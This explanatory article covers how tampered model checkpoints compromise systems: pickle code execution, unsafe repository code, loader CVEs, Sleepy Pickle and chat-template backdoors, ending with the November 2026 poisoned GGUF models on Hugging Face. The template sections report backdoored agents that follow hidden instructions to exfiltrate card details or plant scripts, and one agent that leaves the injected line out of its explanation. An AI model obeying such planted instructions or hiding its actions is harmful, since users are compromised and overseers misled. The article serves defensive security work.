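# Tampered machine learning checkpoints as a way into computer systems

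## What is a model checkpoint, and how does it reach the machines that run it?

A model checkpoint is the saved state of a trained machine learning model. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs its task well, and the checkpoint stores them on disk so that another program can rebuild the model later. Many file formats also store settings, a description of the network's layers, and sometimes instructions that a program carries out while it opens the file. Developers share checkpoints much as they share software. Whoever loads one is opening a file that a stranger made, often on a machine that has a network connection and holds passwords and private data. An attacker who has altered or replaced the file can break into the machine when the file is loaded.

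Most organisations download a checkpoint because training their own costs too much. Engineers usually take a model that someone else trained and either use it as it is or fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on their own data (Kellas, Li and colleagues, *PICKLEBALL*, 2025). They mostly get it from a model hub, a site that stores and distributes models. The company Hugging Face runs the largest. Düzgün counted 3,273,389 public model repositories there on 26 November 2026 for the security site Malspark (*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, 2026). A study from January had counted 2,107,935 (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, 2026), so the hub has grown by about half in roughly a year.

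Many of those repositories hold versions of the same popular models. Siddiq and colleagues link a burst of new repositories in April 2025 to the release of two model families, Llama 4 and Qwen-3, which other users then converted to compressed form and re-uploaded. A person who wants a popular model can easily end up with a copy uploaded by someone who had no part in training it.

### What a repository contains

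A model repository is a folder of files, and the version-control program Git records their history. A typical language model repository holds most of the following.

| Part | Typical file names | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | `pytorch_model.bin`, or files ending in `.safetensors` or `.gguf` | Holds the numbers that training produced |
| Configuration | `config.json` | Describes the network: its type, the number and size of its layers |
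| Tokenizer | `tokenizer_config.json` and a vocabulary file | Splits text into the units that the model reads |
| Chat template | `chat_template.jinja`, or a field in `tokenizer_config.json` | Turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads |
| Repository code | Python files such as `modeling_*.py` | Defines a network design that the loading library lacks |

Most repositories have no Python files, because the common loading libraries already contain code for the standard designs. Researchers who invent a new design have to include the Python that defines it, or every user would have to write it themselves. Siddiq and colleagues found such code in 36,697 Hugging Face repositories, 1.74% of the total. The share of users who come across it is higher, because DeepSeek-R1, one of the best-known open models, includes its own Python. Hugging Face's Transformers library runs these files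 only if the user allows it through a setting called `trust_remote_code`. The files then run with the same permissions as any other program the user starts.

Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) compared the model file formats of five widely used machine learning frameworks in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*. Some formats store everything a program needs to rebuild the model in one call, while others store only the weights and leave the user to supply the code for the network. Google's TensorFlow uses the word "checkpoint" for the weights alone. PyTorch, another framework, can save either the weights or the whole model object in the same underlying format.

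That format is pickle, Python's built-in way of saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding those objects in memory, a process called deserialization. The instructions can call functions, which gives an attacker a way to run code.

Hugging Face released Safetensors in September 2022 as a safer alternative. A Safetensors file contains only numbers and a description of how to arrange them, with no code to run.

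GGUF, a file format introduced in August 2023, stores a language model in a single file for people who run models on their own computers. The file contains the weights, settings and chat template, so anyone who replaces it replaces all three.

Pickle has stayed common despite the alternatives. Kellas and colleagues found in March 2025 that 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained a pickle file, and 21% offered the model only in that format. Publishers who convert a model to Safetensors often leave the old pickle file beside it, so the loading code determines which file a machine opens.

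### From the publisher to the machine

An insurer might use a language model published by a research lab to sort customers' letters. The model's files pass through several places between the lab and the insurer, and different people can change them at each one.

The lab uploads the files through its organisation's account on the hub. Hugging Face's *Access control in organizations* lists four roles for members: read, contributor, write and admin. Members with the write role can change any of the organisation's repositories, while contributors can change only those they created. Large organisations can narrow this access by dividing repositories into resource groups, each with its own members and roles. An attacker who steals a member's password or access token can do whatever that member can do. *ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the American non-profit MITRE keeps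 up to date, notes that stolen credentials may give an attacker write access to models.

The hub's operator controls the storage, so an intruder in the operator's systems could change a model for everyone who downloads it. *Sentry* (2025), a paper on verifying models at the moment of use, lists a compromised hub among its threats, along with interception between the publisher and the hub or between the hub and the user. Defenders should plan for these cases, though the paper does not report them as actual incidents.

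The insurer's download may not come straight from the hub's servers. According to Hugging Face's *Downloading files*, large files can come through a content delivery network, a set of servers around the world that keep copies close to users. Many companies also run their own mirror between their staff and the hub. Anyone who administers the mirror or breaks into it can change what the staff receive. Siddiq and colleagues list compromised mirrors and proxies among the ways an attacker might alter repository code in transit.

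The files then go into a local cache, by default a folder in the user's home directory. Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache* describes the layout, which many programs share, including Transformers, the inference server vLLM and the local runner llama.cpp. Any program running under that user's account can normally write to the folder. To load a file, a library works out which version the user wants and opens the file if it is in that version's folder. It does this without recomputing the file's digest, a short fingerprint that would reveal a change. An altered file in the cache can therefore keep loading, even without a network connection, while the copy on the hub remains clean.

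A careful insurer will copy the version it has chosen into an internal registry, a store from which its own machines load models, instead of letting each employee fetch models separately. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) recommends a registry of specific versions that staff have verified, tested and approved, and security agencies from seven other governments co-signed the guidance. Administrators and any automated job with permission to upload can change the registry's contents. Some organisations store models inside container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run, and an attacker who can write to the container registry can overwrite an image under its existing name. The security company Trend Micro found more than 8,000 container registries exposed to the internet, of which 70% allowed outsiders to write to them, and 1,453 AI models that attackers could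 have exploited in this way. An internal registry protects the insurer only if fewer people can write to it than to the places it replaces.

The model goes from the registry to a data scientist's laptop, a training cluster where the insurer fine-tunes it, or an inference server that answers requests. The exposure on the laptop is much the same as in the cache. Clusters usually keep models on shared disks, where anyone whose account or job has write access can alter a file that a colleague will load later. *Sentry* describes the risk as lasting until the weights enter the graphics processor's memory. A check at the hub cannot catch a later change on the shared disk, so it matters a good deal where along the path the insurer checks the model.

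### Revisions and branch names

Each time a publisher changes a repository, Git records a fixed version of all the files, called a revision, under a 40-character commit identifier. People rarely type these identifiers and instead use a branch name such as "main", a label that moves to the newest revision whenever the publisher adds one. Publishers also attach tags, such as "v1.0", to revisions they want others to find. Tags can also be moved, and the documentation for B615, a rule in the Python security checker Bandit, warns that an attacker can put malicious content behind an existing tag or branch name.

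Unless the user asks for something else, Hugging Face's download function fetches the latest version on the main branch, and a download tool from the chip maker NVIDIA does the same. Suppose an engineer at the insurer tests the model on Monday and approves it. On Wednesday someone with a stolen token uploads a new revision. On Thursday a new server with an empty cache runs the same line of code that the engineer ran and receives different files, although nobody at the insurer has changed anything. The engineer's laptop can also switch to the new files, because the next time it downloads by branch name, the library updates the cache's record of "main" to the new commit identifier.

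If the code gives the full commit identifier instead, the library uses it directly and the new revision has no effect. Few projects do this. In their undated study *Silent Injection*, Hinds and Kammel searched 50,000 leading open-source projects on GitHub and found 1,668 that used Hugging Face's libraries. They rated the way these projects request models as unsafe in 1,618 cases, partly safe in 48 and safe in 2. The ratings do not show that anyone attacked these projects, and a search of source code would miss a company that fixes its versions elsewhere, such as in an internal registry. Even so, 2 out of 1,668 is low enough to conclude that projects normally request models by moving names. Fixing the revision only keeps the files the same, so files that were malicious when tested stay malicious.

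### Initial access, and two kinds of malicious checkpoint

Security teams describe an intrusion as a series of stages, and most use MITRE's names for them. MITRE's general catalogue, ATT&CK, defines initial access as the stage at which the attacker is "trying to get into your network". The longer definition in MITRE's *Initial Access* adds that the attacker uses some entry point to gain a first foothold there. ATLAS adapts the idea to AI, where the target may be a network, a phone or a device such as a sensor platform. A foothold is the position the attacker has gained, and it may be weak. If a data scientist loads a malicious checkpoint on a laptop, the foothold might be one running program with that person's permissions, and the attacker loses it when the program ends. Keeping a foothold is a separate stage, which MITRE calls persistence.

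ATLAS files malicious models under AI Supply Chain Compromise because the harm comes in with something the victim chose to fetch. A tampered checkpoint is a genuine one that someone other than its publisher has altered, whether through a hijacked account, a compromised mirror or a poisoned cache. A lookalike repository imitates a known publisher or model without altering anything genuine. Siddiq and colleagues describe an attacker who downloads a harmless model, adds malicious code and uploads the result to their own account as an improved version. This counts as a lookalike because the original is untouched. Checking the repository's name carefully protects an engineer from lookalikes but not from tampered files, which can arrive under exactly the right name.

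Some malicious checkpoints fit neither description. MITRE's *AI Supply Chain Rug Pull* describes a publisher who offers a legitimate component, waits until people rely on it, and then releases a malicious update. Because the publisher is the attacker, a check that the file came from its publisher would pass.

### Three ways in

Any kind of tampered checkpoint that a victim fetches can give the attacker initial access by running code when it is loaded, exploiting a flaw in the loader, or steering someone who uses the model. MITRE covers all three in one ATLAS entry, Unsafe AI Artifacts.

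Code that runs when a checkpoint loads relies on features working as designed. Pickle files can call functions, and repository code runs once the user has allowed it.

A flaw in the loader lets an attacker run code from a file that should only hold data. Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown flaws like this, including some in a Keras setting called "safe mode". *CVE-2026-4372*, an entry in the public vulnerability database OSV, describes a flaw in the Transformers library before version 5.3.0. A malicious `config.json` could make the library fetch Python code from the attacker's repository and run it, even if the user had not enabled `trust_remote_code`.

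A checkpoint can also carry content that steers the user or an AI agent, without calling a function or exploiting a flaw. MITRE added an ATLAS entry for altered chat templates and similar files in July 2026, and Düzgün has since found altered templates in live models on Hugging Face. In one group of models, the template added a hidden instruction to begin every answer with a command, which a user might copy and run. In another, when the user's message contained a trigger phrase, the template inserted an instruction for an agent with command-line access to download and run a script.

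## How can loading a checkpoint run an attacker's code?

Almost all the malicious models on Hugging Face use pickle, according to Kellas and colleagues. Loading a pickle file can run an attacker's code because of how Python rebuilds the saved objects.

### The pickle machine

A pickle file is a program. Comments in Python's source code describe it as a sequence of instructions for a "virtual pickle machine", a small interpreter built into Python. The machine runs each instruction once, in order, ending with one called STOP.

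The machine works on a stack, a pile of objects where instructions add and remove items at the top. If the file holds a list of the numbers 1 and 2, one instruction puts an empty list on the stack, others put the numbers above it, and another moves the numbers into the list. At the STOP instruction, Python returns the object on top. The machine also has numbered slots, called the memo, where it can keep objects to use again.

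The pickle machine has no loops, conditions or arithmetic, but two of its instructions let a pickle file run any Python code. *Never a dill moment* (2021), from the security company Trail of Bits, describes how they work. GLOBAL contains the name of a module, which is a file of Python code, and the name of a function or class inside it. The machine imports the module and puts the function or class on the stack. REDUCE takes a function and its arguments from the stack, calls the function, and puts the result in their place. The function runs in ordinary Python, outside the pickle machine, so the machine's limits do not apply to it. Later versions of pickle added variants of these instructions, and some other instructions can also run code, for instance by creating an object of a class that the file names.

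According to the Python documentation's *pickle* page, saving a function stores its name and its module's name but none of its code. The module has to exist on the machine that loads the file, so an attacker cannot define a new function inside a pickle. The attacker can instead store a program in the file as text and have the pickle pass it to a built-in function that runs any text as Python code. GLOBAL can also run code without REDUCE, because Python runs a module's code when it first imports the module.

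Before version 2.3, Python's developers tried to limit which functions a pickle could call, and REDUCE raised an error for many functions unless they had been registered as safe. The developers removed these checks in version 2.3, and comments in the source describe the change as "the abandonment of any pretense" that loading pickles from untrusted parties might be safe. Nobody had done the security analysis needed to guarantee this, and the developers saw no use that justified doing one. The Python documentation now warns against loading data from untrusted sources.

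### A file that prints a sentence

Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* works through a harmless example. It starts with a pickle file that holds one piece of text, "my friend needs to know this". The writer then adds a few instructions at the front with Fickling, a tool that Trail of Bits made for examining and editing pickle files. When a program loads the edited file, the machine goes through these steps, leaving out some bookkeeping:

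| Step | What the instruction does | What is on the stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Imports the built-in function that runs text as code | The function |
| 2 | Adds a line of Python, stored as text, that prints "you've been pwned !" | The function, with the text above it |
| 3 | Calls the function with the text, and the message appears on the screen | The call's empty result |
| 4 | Adds the original text | The empty result, with the original text above it |
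| 5 | Stops and returns the top object | |

The program receives the original text, as it would have from the clean file. The empty result stays lower in the stack, where nothing uses it. The message on the screen is the only sign to the user that anything happened, and an attacker would leave it out.

The message appears at step 3, before the program has received anything. With a model, the attacker's code likewise finishes its work before anyone gives the model any input, so an engineer who loads a file only to see whether it works has already run the code. Deleting the file afterwards does not undo what the code did.

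The pickle machine is part of the Python interpreter that loads the file, so the functions it calls have the same rights as the account running the loading program, whether that account belongs to a data scientist on a laptop or to an inference server. Trail of Bits showed this in 2021 by adding code to an existing PyTorch model. When the model loaded, the code listed the files in the current directory and sent them to a remote server.

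Even inspecting a pickle file can run an attacker's code, because Python's command for displaying a pickle's contents loads the file, which runs its instructions. The pickletools module lists the instructions without running them, and the Python documentation recommends it for files from untrusted sources. Fickling also traces what a file would do without running it.

### Why ordinary models need the same instructions

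Ordinary models would stop loading if Python's developers removed GLOBAL and REDUCE, or if a loader rejected any file that uses them.

According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, PyTorch has saved each checkpoint as a ZIP archive since version 1.6. The archive contains a folder of raw numbers, split into blocks called storages, and a pickle file named `data.pkl` that describes the saved object without those numbers. Rebuilding a tensor, a grid of numbers with a particular shape, requires finding the right storage and arranging its contents correctly.

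Pickle has instructions for common types such as whole numbers and lists, but none for tensors, so a tensor library has to supply a function that rebuilds them. When a program saves a tensor, Python writes that function's name and arguments into the pickle file. When another program loads the tensor, Python imports the function and calls it.

Kellas and colleagues illustrate this with a toy library. Its tensor class has a method that gives Python the name of a weight-reading function and the name of the file to read. When the checkpoint is loaded, the pickle machine calls the function with that filename, and the function reads the weights and returns a finished tensor. The printing example used the same kinds of instruction. The two differ only in which function is called and with what arguments, and judging those is much harder than checking whether a file contains any calls.

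A loader can still allow some functions and refuse others, because Python lets programmers replace the step that looks up a function by name. PyTorch's weights-only mode uses an approved list, which has to include the functions that rebuild plain tensors. Real models need other functions too. Kellas and colleagues examined popular Hugging Face repositories and found 36 functions and classes outside PyTorch's default list, many of them from major libraries such as Transformers and the numerical library NumPy.

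Trail of Bits reported its concerns to PyTorch's maintainers in January 2021, and they replied that users were responsible for making sure third-party models were trustworthy. The maintainers did not make weights-only loading the default until PyTorch 2.6, released in January 2025.

### Sleepy Pickle

Code that runs while a checkpoint loads can also alter the model being loaded. Trail of Bits demonstrated this with a technique it named Sleepy Pickle, in *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (2024). The researchers reasoned that isolation, limited privileges and firewalls may stop an attacker's code from doing much on an unfamiliar machine, but the attacker knows which model the file contains, and people will use that model.

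The added code can change some of the weights in memory. It can also replace the model's methods, which are the functions a program calls to run data through the model. The researchers built three demonstrations.

For the first, they used GPT-2-XL, an early language model from OpenAI. With a version of ROME, a published model-editing method, they found a small change to the weights that made the model treat "Drinking bleach cures the flu" as a fact while keeping its other knowledge. They then appended code to the clean model's pickle file to apply the change during loading. This kind of change can add less than 0.1% to the file's size. The code first checked the computer's time zone, which would let an attacker poison the model only in some parts of the world.

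Another demonstration replaced the function that runs the model with one that also recorded users' private data. When a document contained a secret trigger word, the model returned everything it had recorded. An attacker could collect the data by submitting such a document through the application's normal interface, so a firewall that blocks unexpected outgoing connections would not stop the theft. In the last demonstration, the altered model added malicious links to its summaries of web pages.

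The weights stored in these files still match the publisher's, so comparing the weights would find nothing wrong. The altered model exists only in memory, but the added instructions have to be in a pickle file, where anyone could detect them by listing the file's instructions or comparing its digest with the original's. Trail of Bits's statement that the exploit leaves no trace on disk is therefore true only of the altered model. Checking the model file alone may not be enough, because, according to Trail of Bits, a pickle file with no model in it can still corrupt a model that the same program loads.

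Researchers demonstrated these attacks on systems they had set up themselves. The attacks widen the group of possible victims, because even if the server holds nothing the attacker's code can steal, the people who use the model may still receive false advice or malicious links.

### Repository code and the trust setting

A pickle file looks like data but contains a program. A model repository can also include ordinary code files, which the loading library finds through the model's configuration file.

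In *FaceHugger*, Zaban and Shani (2026) explain how loading a model can run an attacker's code in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. A developer typically loads a model with one line of code that names the repository. The library reads the repository's configuration file, which lists the classes to use for each part of the model, such as one that splits up the user's prompt and another that turns the model's output into pixels. If the model needs a class that diffusers lacks, the configuration names a Python file in the repository, and the library imports that file, which runs the code in it.

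By default, the library raises an error instead of running the code. The error message contains the Python file's name, a link to the file, and a note that setting `trust_remote_code` to true will let the code run. The setting doesn't limit what the code can do, so the code can then open network connections or start other programs.

Developers turn the setting on because the model will not load without it. The error message gives the exact setting, so a developer busy with other work can add it in seconds. Reading the Python file properly takes much longer and requires someone who can recognise malicious code. Zaban and Shani describe a process in which the user reviews the code and then approves it, but the library cannot check whether anyone did the review.

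Once the approval setting is in a script, it applies every time the script runs, even if the files on the branch have changed since the developer read them. Zaban and Shani found that the code could change even during a single load. When the Transformers library reads a model's configuration, it records the commit identifier so that it can fetch the remaining files from the same revision. On some loading paths, it failed to pass the identifier to the step that fetches the Python code. If someone updated the repository between those two steps, the library fetched the newer code, printed a warning, and ran it.

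A malicious publisher with a good reputation could exploit this by adding harmful code and soon removing it. Users who had approved the harmless version would see a warning, but many might ignore it because they trusted the publisher. Hugging Face's security team acknowledged the flaw. The warning includes advice to pin the model to a specific revision.

### The 2026 flaws in diffusers

Flaws in diffusers let repository code run even when the user had not approved it. Developers download the library about 7 million times a month, and many use it in automated systems where nobody watches each load.

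Zaban and Shani, of the security company Zafran, traced the flaws to the way diffusers split model loading into two stages. The first stage, which downloaded the files, read the configuration and raised the error if the model needed custom code that the user had not allowed. The second stage read the configuration again from the copy on disk, worked out which Python file to import, and imported it. Only the first stage checked `trust_remote_code`, so if the second found custom code that the first had missed, it ran the code without permission.

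There turned out to be five ways for this to happen, which the public vulnerability records group under three numbers.

**CVE-2026-44827** came from the way the library handled a missing value. If the user did not name a custom pipeline, which is the code that coordinates the model's parts, the loading stage still built a filename for one. Python represents a missing value as `None`, so the library looked for a file called `None.py` and imported it if it existed. The download stage handled the missing value differently and did not count the file as custom code. *CVE-2026-44827 Detail*, the entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), lists version 0.37.0 as affected.

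**CVE-2026-45804** arose because the download stage fetched the configuration in one request and the rest of the repository in another. Unless the user had specified a revision, each request fetched the newest version on the main branch. Someone with write access could change the repository between the requests, so that the library checked a harmless configuration and then loaded a harmful one.

The gap lasted about 0.3 seconds in Zaban and Shani's tests and about 0.5 seconds according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2446* (2026). An attacker was unlikely to hit it for one chosen victim, but could catch a fraction of the people downloading a popular repository by repeatedly switching between harmless and harmful versions. The attack worked only when the library had to download files, so a machine with a complete copy in its cache was safe. Giving the full commit identifier also prevented the attack,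 because both requests then fetched the same revision.

**CVE-2026-44513** covers three cases that a GitHub user called Vancir reported. In the first, a developer loaded a model from one repository and its custom pipeline from another. The library checked the first repository's list of files, found no custom code, and ran the code from the second. In the other two, the user loaded a model from a folder on their own computer. The library checked for custom code during the download stage, which it skipped because there was nothing to download. It then imported a custom pipeline from the hub in one case and ran custom components stored in the local folder in the other.

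The local cases matter to organisations that follow good practice, such as the insurer from the previous section, which copies approved models into an internal registry. Its servers may well load those models from a folder, and diffusers did not stop Python files in the folder from running, even with `trust_remote_code` off. An attacker would still have had to get the files into the approved copy. But if the insurer's reviewers had relied on the setting to block repository code, they would have had no reason to look for Python files there.

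Zaban and Shani call the shared cause a "time-of-check to time-of-use" flaw, meaning that software checks something and then acts on it after it may have changed. The label fits the timing attack well but the others less well, since nothing in those had to change between the check and the load. OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026) gives a broader explanation that covers all of them, which is that the check was in the download function instead of where the library loads code.

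Hugging Face fixed the flaws in diffusers 0.38.0, released on 30 April 2026, six weeks after Zafran's first report. The new version runs the check in the function that loads all repository code, wherever the code comes from. OSV advised anyone who could not upgrade at once to search local model folders for unexpected Python files before loading the models. Zaban and Shani report no attacks that used these flaws.

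### Bugs in loaders for data-only formats

A malicious file can exploit bugs in the program that loads it, even if the file's format contains no instructions and does not refer to any Python files. For example, many people load GGUF files with llama.cpp, which is written in C and C++. Programs in these languages manage memory directly, so a mistake in calculating a size can let data from a file overwrite other parts of the program's memory.

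The header of a GGUF file gives the size and shape of each tensor. The loader multiplies these numbers to work out how much memory to set aside, then copies the data into it. Computers store whole numbers in a fixed number of digits, so a result that is too large wraps round to a small one, as a car's odometer returns to zero. An attacker can choose dimensions that cause this error, called an integer overflow, so that the loader sets aside too little memory for the data.

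Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-33298* (2026) describes a flaw in llama.cpp. With certain tensor dimensions, the function that calculates a tensor's size could return 4 megabytes when the true size was in exabytes (an exabyte is a trillion megabytes). When llama.cpp later used the tensor, it went past the end of the memory it had set aside, which could let an attacker run code. The developers fixed the flaw in build b7824.

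A related flaw affected the part of llama.cpp that first reads the file. *CVE-2026-27940* (2026), published by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reports that a malicious GGUF file could write at least 528 bytes of the attacker's choosing past the end of the memory set aside for it. This overwrite may only crash the program. Whether an attacker can use it to run code depends on what lies next to the overwritten area and on the operating system's protections.

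The developers had already tried to fix a similar problem in the same file. *CVE-2025-53630*, in the GCVE vulnerability database, describes an integer overflow in the GGUF reader that could make it read or write outside the proper area of memory. According to INCIBE, the fix missed some parts of the code, and the 2026 flaw bypassed it. Build b8146 fixed the remaining problem, so llama.cpp users need that build or a later one to be protected from both 2026 flaws.

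Keras, a library for building neural networks, had a flaw that exposed files instead of corrupting memory. Keras stores weights in HDF5, a general format for scientific data. An HDF5 file can refer to data stored in another file, which is useful for scientists with very large datasets. Keras followed these references when it loaded weights, so a malicious weights file could point to any file the loading program could read, and Keras would copy that file's contents into the model's tensors (GitLab, *CVE-2026-1669*, 2026).

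The attacker did not gain the ability to run code. To see the stolen data, the attacker would have needed the model's answers or a copy of the model saved after loading. An online service that loads customers' models and returns their predictions would provide the answers. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model and publishes the result could release the stolen data without realising it. A file containing passwords or access keys would be a good target, since the attacker could use them to get into other systems.

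Keras's safe mode, which restricts the objects Keras rebuilds from a file, did not prevent this because it does not cover reading weights. NVD's *CVE-2026-1669 Detail* lists versions 3.0.0 to 3.13.1 as affected. The first fix was incomplete here too. In July 2026, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12480* reported that versions up to and including 3.13.2 still followed references made through a different HDF5 feature, virtual datasets. A malicious model could use these to make Keras read other HDF5 files on the victim's computer, including the weights of the victim's own models.

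## Can a checkpoint cause a break-in if it runs no code when loaded?

A checkpoint that runs no code when loaded can still cause a break-in if a person or program acts on what the model writes. People copy commands from a model's answers, and AI agents turn some of its output directly into actions. An attacker can steer that output by changing the chat template or the weights. Neither change needs a function call in a pickle file, user-approved repository code, or a bug in the loader.

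### How a chat template adds text the user never sees

A language model reads one continuous piece of text, but a chat program stores a conversation as separate messages. Each message has a label for its author: the user, the model, or "system", the label for standing instructions from whoever runs the application. Before every reply, the program running the model uses a chat template to join the messages into one text, with markers around each message to show whose it is. Developers usually write the template in Jinja2, a small language with conditions and loops.

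Suppose an employee at the insurer asks a local model to summarise a letter. The publisher's template would combine the insurer's standing instructions, the employee's request, and a marker showing where the reply should begin. An altered template can add a sentence from the attacker, marked as a system instruction. The chat window shows only the employee's messages and the model's replies, so the employee never sees the added sentence. Chat models are trained to give system instructions a great deal of weight, and nothing in the text distinguishes the attacker's instruction from the insurer's.

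The template can also add the sentence only when the latest message contains a certain phrase, called a trigger. Without the trigger, it produces the same text as the original template, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the change.

In 2024 llama-cpp-python, which lets Python programs use llama.cpp, turned out to run templates without restrictions, so a malicious template could execute Python on the user's machine. The developers fixed this flaw (CVE-2024-34359). Düzgün points out that runtimes written in C++ use a restricted template engine with no Python behind it, so the same attack does not work there. But the restriction does not limit the text a template writes for the model. An engine that blocked conditions and system messages would break ordinary models, because legitimate templates need them too, for instance to describe the tools a model can use.

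### Experiments with altered templates

Fogel described the method for the company Pillar Security in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (July 2025). Fogel, Cohen and colleagues then tested it in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) on eighteen open models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion weights. They changed fewer than ten lines in each template and left the weights alone. They ran every model with the original template and with the altered one, each with and without the trigger phrase. This separates the effect of the altered template from any effect of the phrase itself.

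One test used 500 factual questions per condition. When a prompt contained the trigger "please answer precisely", the altered template added an instruction to give wrong but plausible answers. Average accuracy fell from 90% to 15%. With only the trigger or only the altered template, accuracy changed by less than two percentage points on average. The wrong answers were hard to spot. For example, one model had correctly answered that Nikola Tesla's father wanted him to become a priest, but with both the trigger and the altered template it answered "a doctor".

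In another test, the hidden instruction was to include a web link chosen by the attacker. Models included the link about 90% of the time when it was visible, 81% when it was in a comment that web browsers do not display, and 67% when it was encoded. They never included it in the other three conditions. The researchers repeated their tests with three of the models on four inference engines: llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. Success rates stayed within about 5% of the llama.cpp results. All four engines apply the template before the model runs, so the model receives the same altered text from each.

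A model's wrong answer doesn't give an attacker access to a network, and a link does so only if someone follows it to something harmful. An AI agent can provide access more directly because the model writes requests called tool calls, which the surrounding software carries out, for example by sending an email, editing a file or running a command.

Fogel and colleagues tested three models in 3,868 runs across two agent benchmarks. On AgentDojo, which covers tasks such as banking and travel booking, two of the models carried out the attacker's task in 61% and 69% of triggered runs. Without the trigger, the rate was never above 0.8%. The third model, Qwen3-8B, reached only 19%, but most of its failures occurred because it attended only to the user's task or ran out of space before it finished reasoning. In every successful run, it accepted the hidden instruction as a priority in its written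 reasoning.

The benchmarks' defences hardly helped, because most of them target malicious text in messages, documents or tool results, and the model receives the template's text as a system instruction. On Agent Security Bench, one defence cut the attack's success rate with one model from 83% to 36%, but it also stopped the model from completing any ordinary tasks. These figures measure how often a model follows a hidden instruction in a test environment, not how often an attacker breaks into a real system.

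Two demonstrations with real agent software came closer to a break-in. In the first, a browsing agent was buying two items from a mock shop. When the checkout form appeared, the template added an instruction to send the customer's name, address and card details to a server the researchers controlled. The agent sent them in all four triggered trials and then completed the purchase normally. The attacker would have the card number but no access to the customer's computer.

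The second used OpenHands, a platform for software-writing agents. When the developer typed "make it production ready", the agent did the work but also added a line to the web page that loaded a script from the researchers' server, and its explanation did not mention the line. When somebody opened the finished application, the script sent back a token for the developer's code editor, which would have let anyone who had it sign in to the developer's working environment. That is a foothold in MITRE's sense, and no file ran code on loading. The attack required the developer to use the expected phrase and then open the application without noticing the added line, and the researchers ran only five trials of one set-up.

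*BadTemplate* (2026) describes the same basic attack on models that classify text, again with a hidden instruction in the template and no training.

Fogel and colleagues reported the problem in June 2025. Hugging Face decided that the problem concerned how its site displays templates and was not a vulnerability. LM Studio, which makes a desktop program for running models locally, replied that users were responsible for reviewing what they download.

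For some time, there was little sign that attackers were interested. In *Trust at Inference Time*, Hodgkinson examined the templates of about 156,000 GGUF models for the software company Splunk, using a list from January 2026. After removing duplicates, Hodgkinson found about 50 templates worth reading, none of which looked malicious, and called template poisoning "a plausible but currently unexploited risk". Hodgkinson downloaded only about the first 20 megabytes of each file, which is where the template sits, so the survey would have missed anything hidden at the end.

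### The November 2026 campaigns

Ten months later, Düzgün scanned every public model repository on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts, Mir2k and timdedid. All five were advertised as "uncensored", meaning altered to refuse fewer requests. The original publishers rarely release such versions, so people who want them are used to downloading them from strangers.

| | Mir2k | timdedid |
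|---|---|---|
| Repositories | 2 | 3, holding identical models |
| Downloads by 27 November | 1,946 | 482 |
| Uploaded | 22 and 24 November | 21 and 22 November |
| Text the template added | An instruction to begin every answer with a command | A fake system instruction to download and run a script |
| When it added the text | Always, from 26 November | When the user's message contained "What is" |
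| Who had to act | A person who pasted the command | An agent with permission to run commands |

Mir2k prepared the attack in stages. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the account created fourteen repositories on 22 November. Twelve were empty and named after models that other companies had not yet released, presumably to catch people searching for them on launch day. The other two held working models, and each model file had an 11.47-megabyte Windows program attached after the weights, uncompressed in one and compressed in the other. The chat templates were harmless at first.

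On 26 November Mir2k replaced both templates twice, about nine hours apart. The new templates added a French system message that made the model begin every answer with a line of PowerShell, the Windows command language. If the user pasted the line into PowerShell, it found the model file on the disk, extracted the hidden program and ran it. The first version looked for the file in the Downloads folder, while the second searched the user's whole profile. People who had downloaded a model before that day had the program on their disks but not the template that would lead them to start it.

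Düzgün named the program "ollie". It is a remote access trojan, which lets an attacker control the computer from a distance. It steals saved passwords from the Chrome, Edge and Brave browsers, though KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) notes that it cannot read entries protected by Chrome's newer encryption. It also targets two cryptocurrency wallets, records keystrokes and the webcam, and mines cryptocurrency when the computer is idle. A scheduled task restarts it every ten minutes, so anyone who pasted the line on an ordinary Windows computer would have given the attacker access that continued after the chat program closed.

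The timdedid models were small, with 1.7 billion weights, and their descriptions were aimed at people who work in security. When a message contained "What is", the template inserted a fake system instruction for an agent with a PowerShell tool. The agent was to download a script from a hacked website and run it in a hidden window. Malspark could not recover the script, so nobody has said publicly what it did. An ordinary chat program would have had no tool to carry out the instruction. An agent would have run the command only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run it.

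Press accounts give different download totals and takedown dates, mostly because they describe different days. When Malspark published its findings on 27 November, all five repositories were still online, and its report counted 2,428 downloads in total. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, reported on 28 November that Hugging Face had disabled all five for breaching its content policy. By then the count had reached 2,807. KIberblick confirmed on 29 November that all five were disabled, but found a copy of a timdedid model still available from Ollama, a separate service for downloading and running models. The Ollama page showed 173 downloads, and the file's digest matched one from Düzgün's analysis.

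The number of infected computers is unknown, according to KIberblick. Düzgün's headline gives a figure of more than 2,400 victims, but Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, as Düzgün notes in the article. Most of the Mir2k downloads may also have happened before the template was changed, since the files had already been up for days.

### Why the program could hide after the weights

A GGUF file contains, in order, a header, the settings and template, a table of each tensor's position and size, and the weights. Runtimes such as llama.cpp read only these parts, so extra bytes after the last tensor don't change the model's answers or cause a warning.

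Safetensors files have a similar table, but the Safetensors loader also checks that the tensors listed in the table fill the file exactly. If someone adds a program to the end, the sizes no longer match and the loader refuses the file, so Mir2k's hiding place would not have worked in that format. Template poisoning would still work, because a repository with Safetensors weights usually keeps its chat template in a separate file that the check does not cover.

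Keeping the program in the model file helped the attacker because the victim had already downloaded the program along with the model, so the pasted command did not need to fetch anything from the internet.

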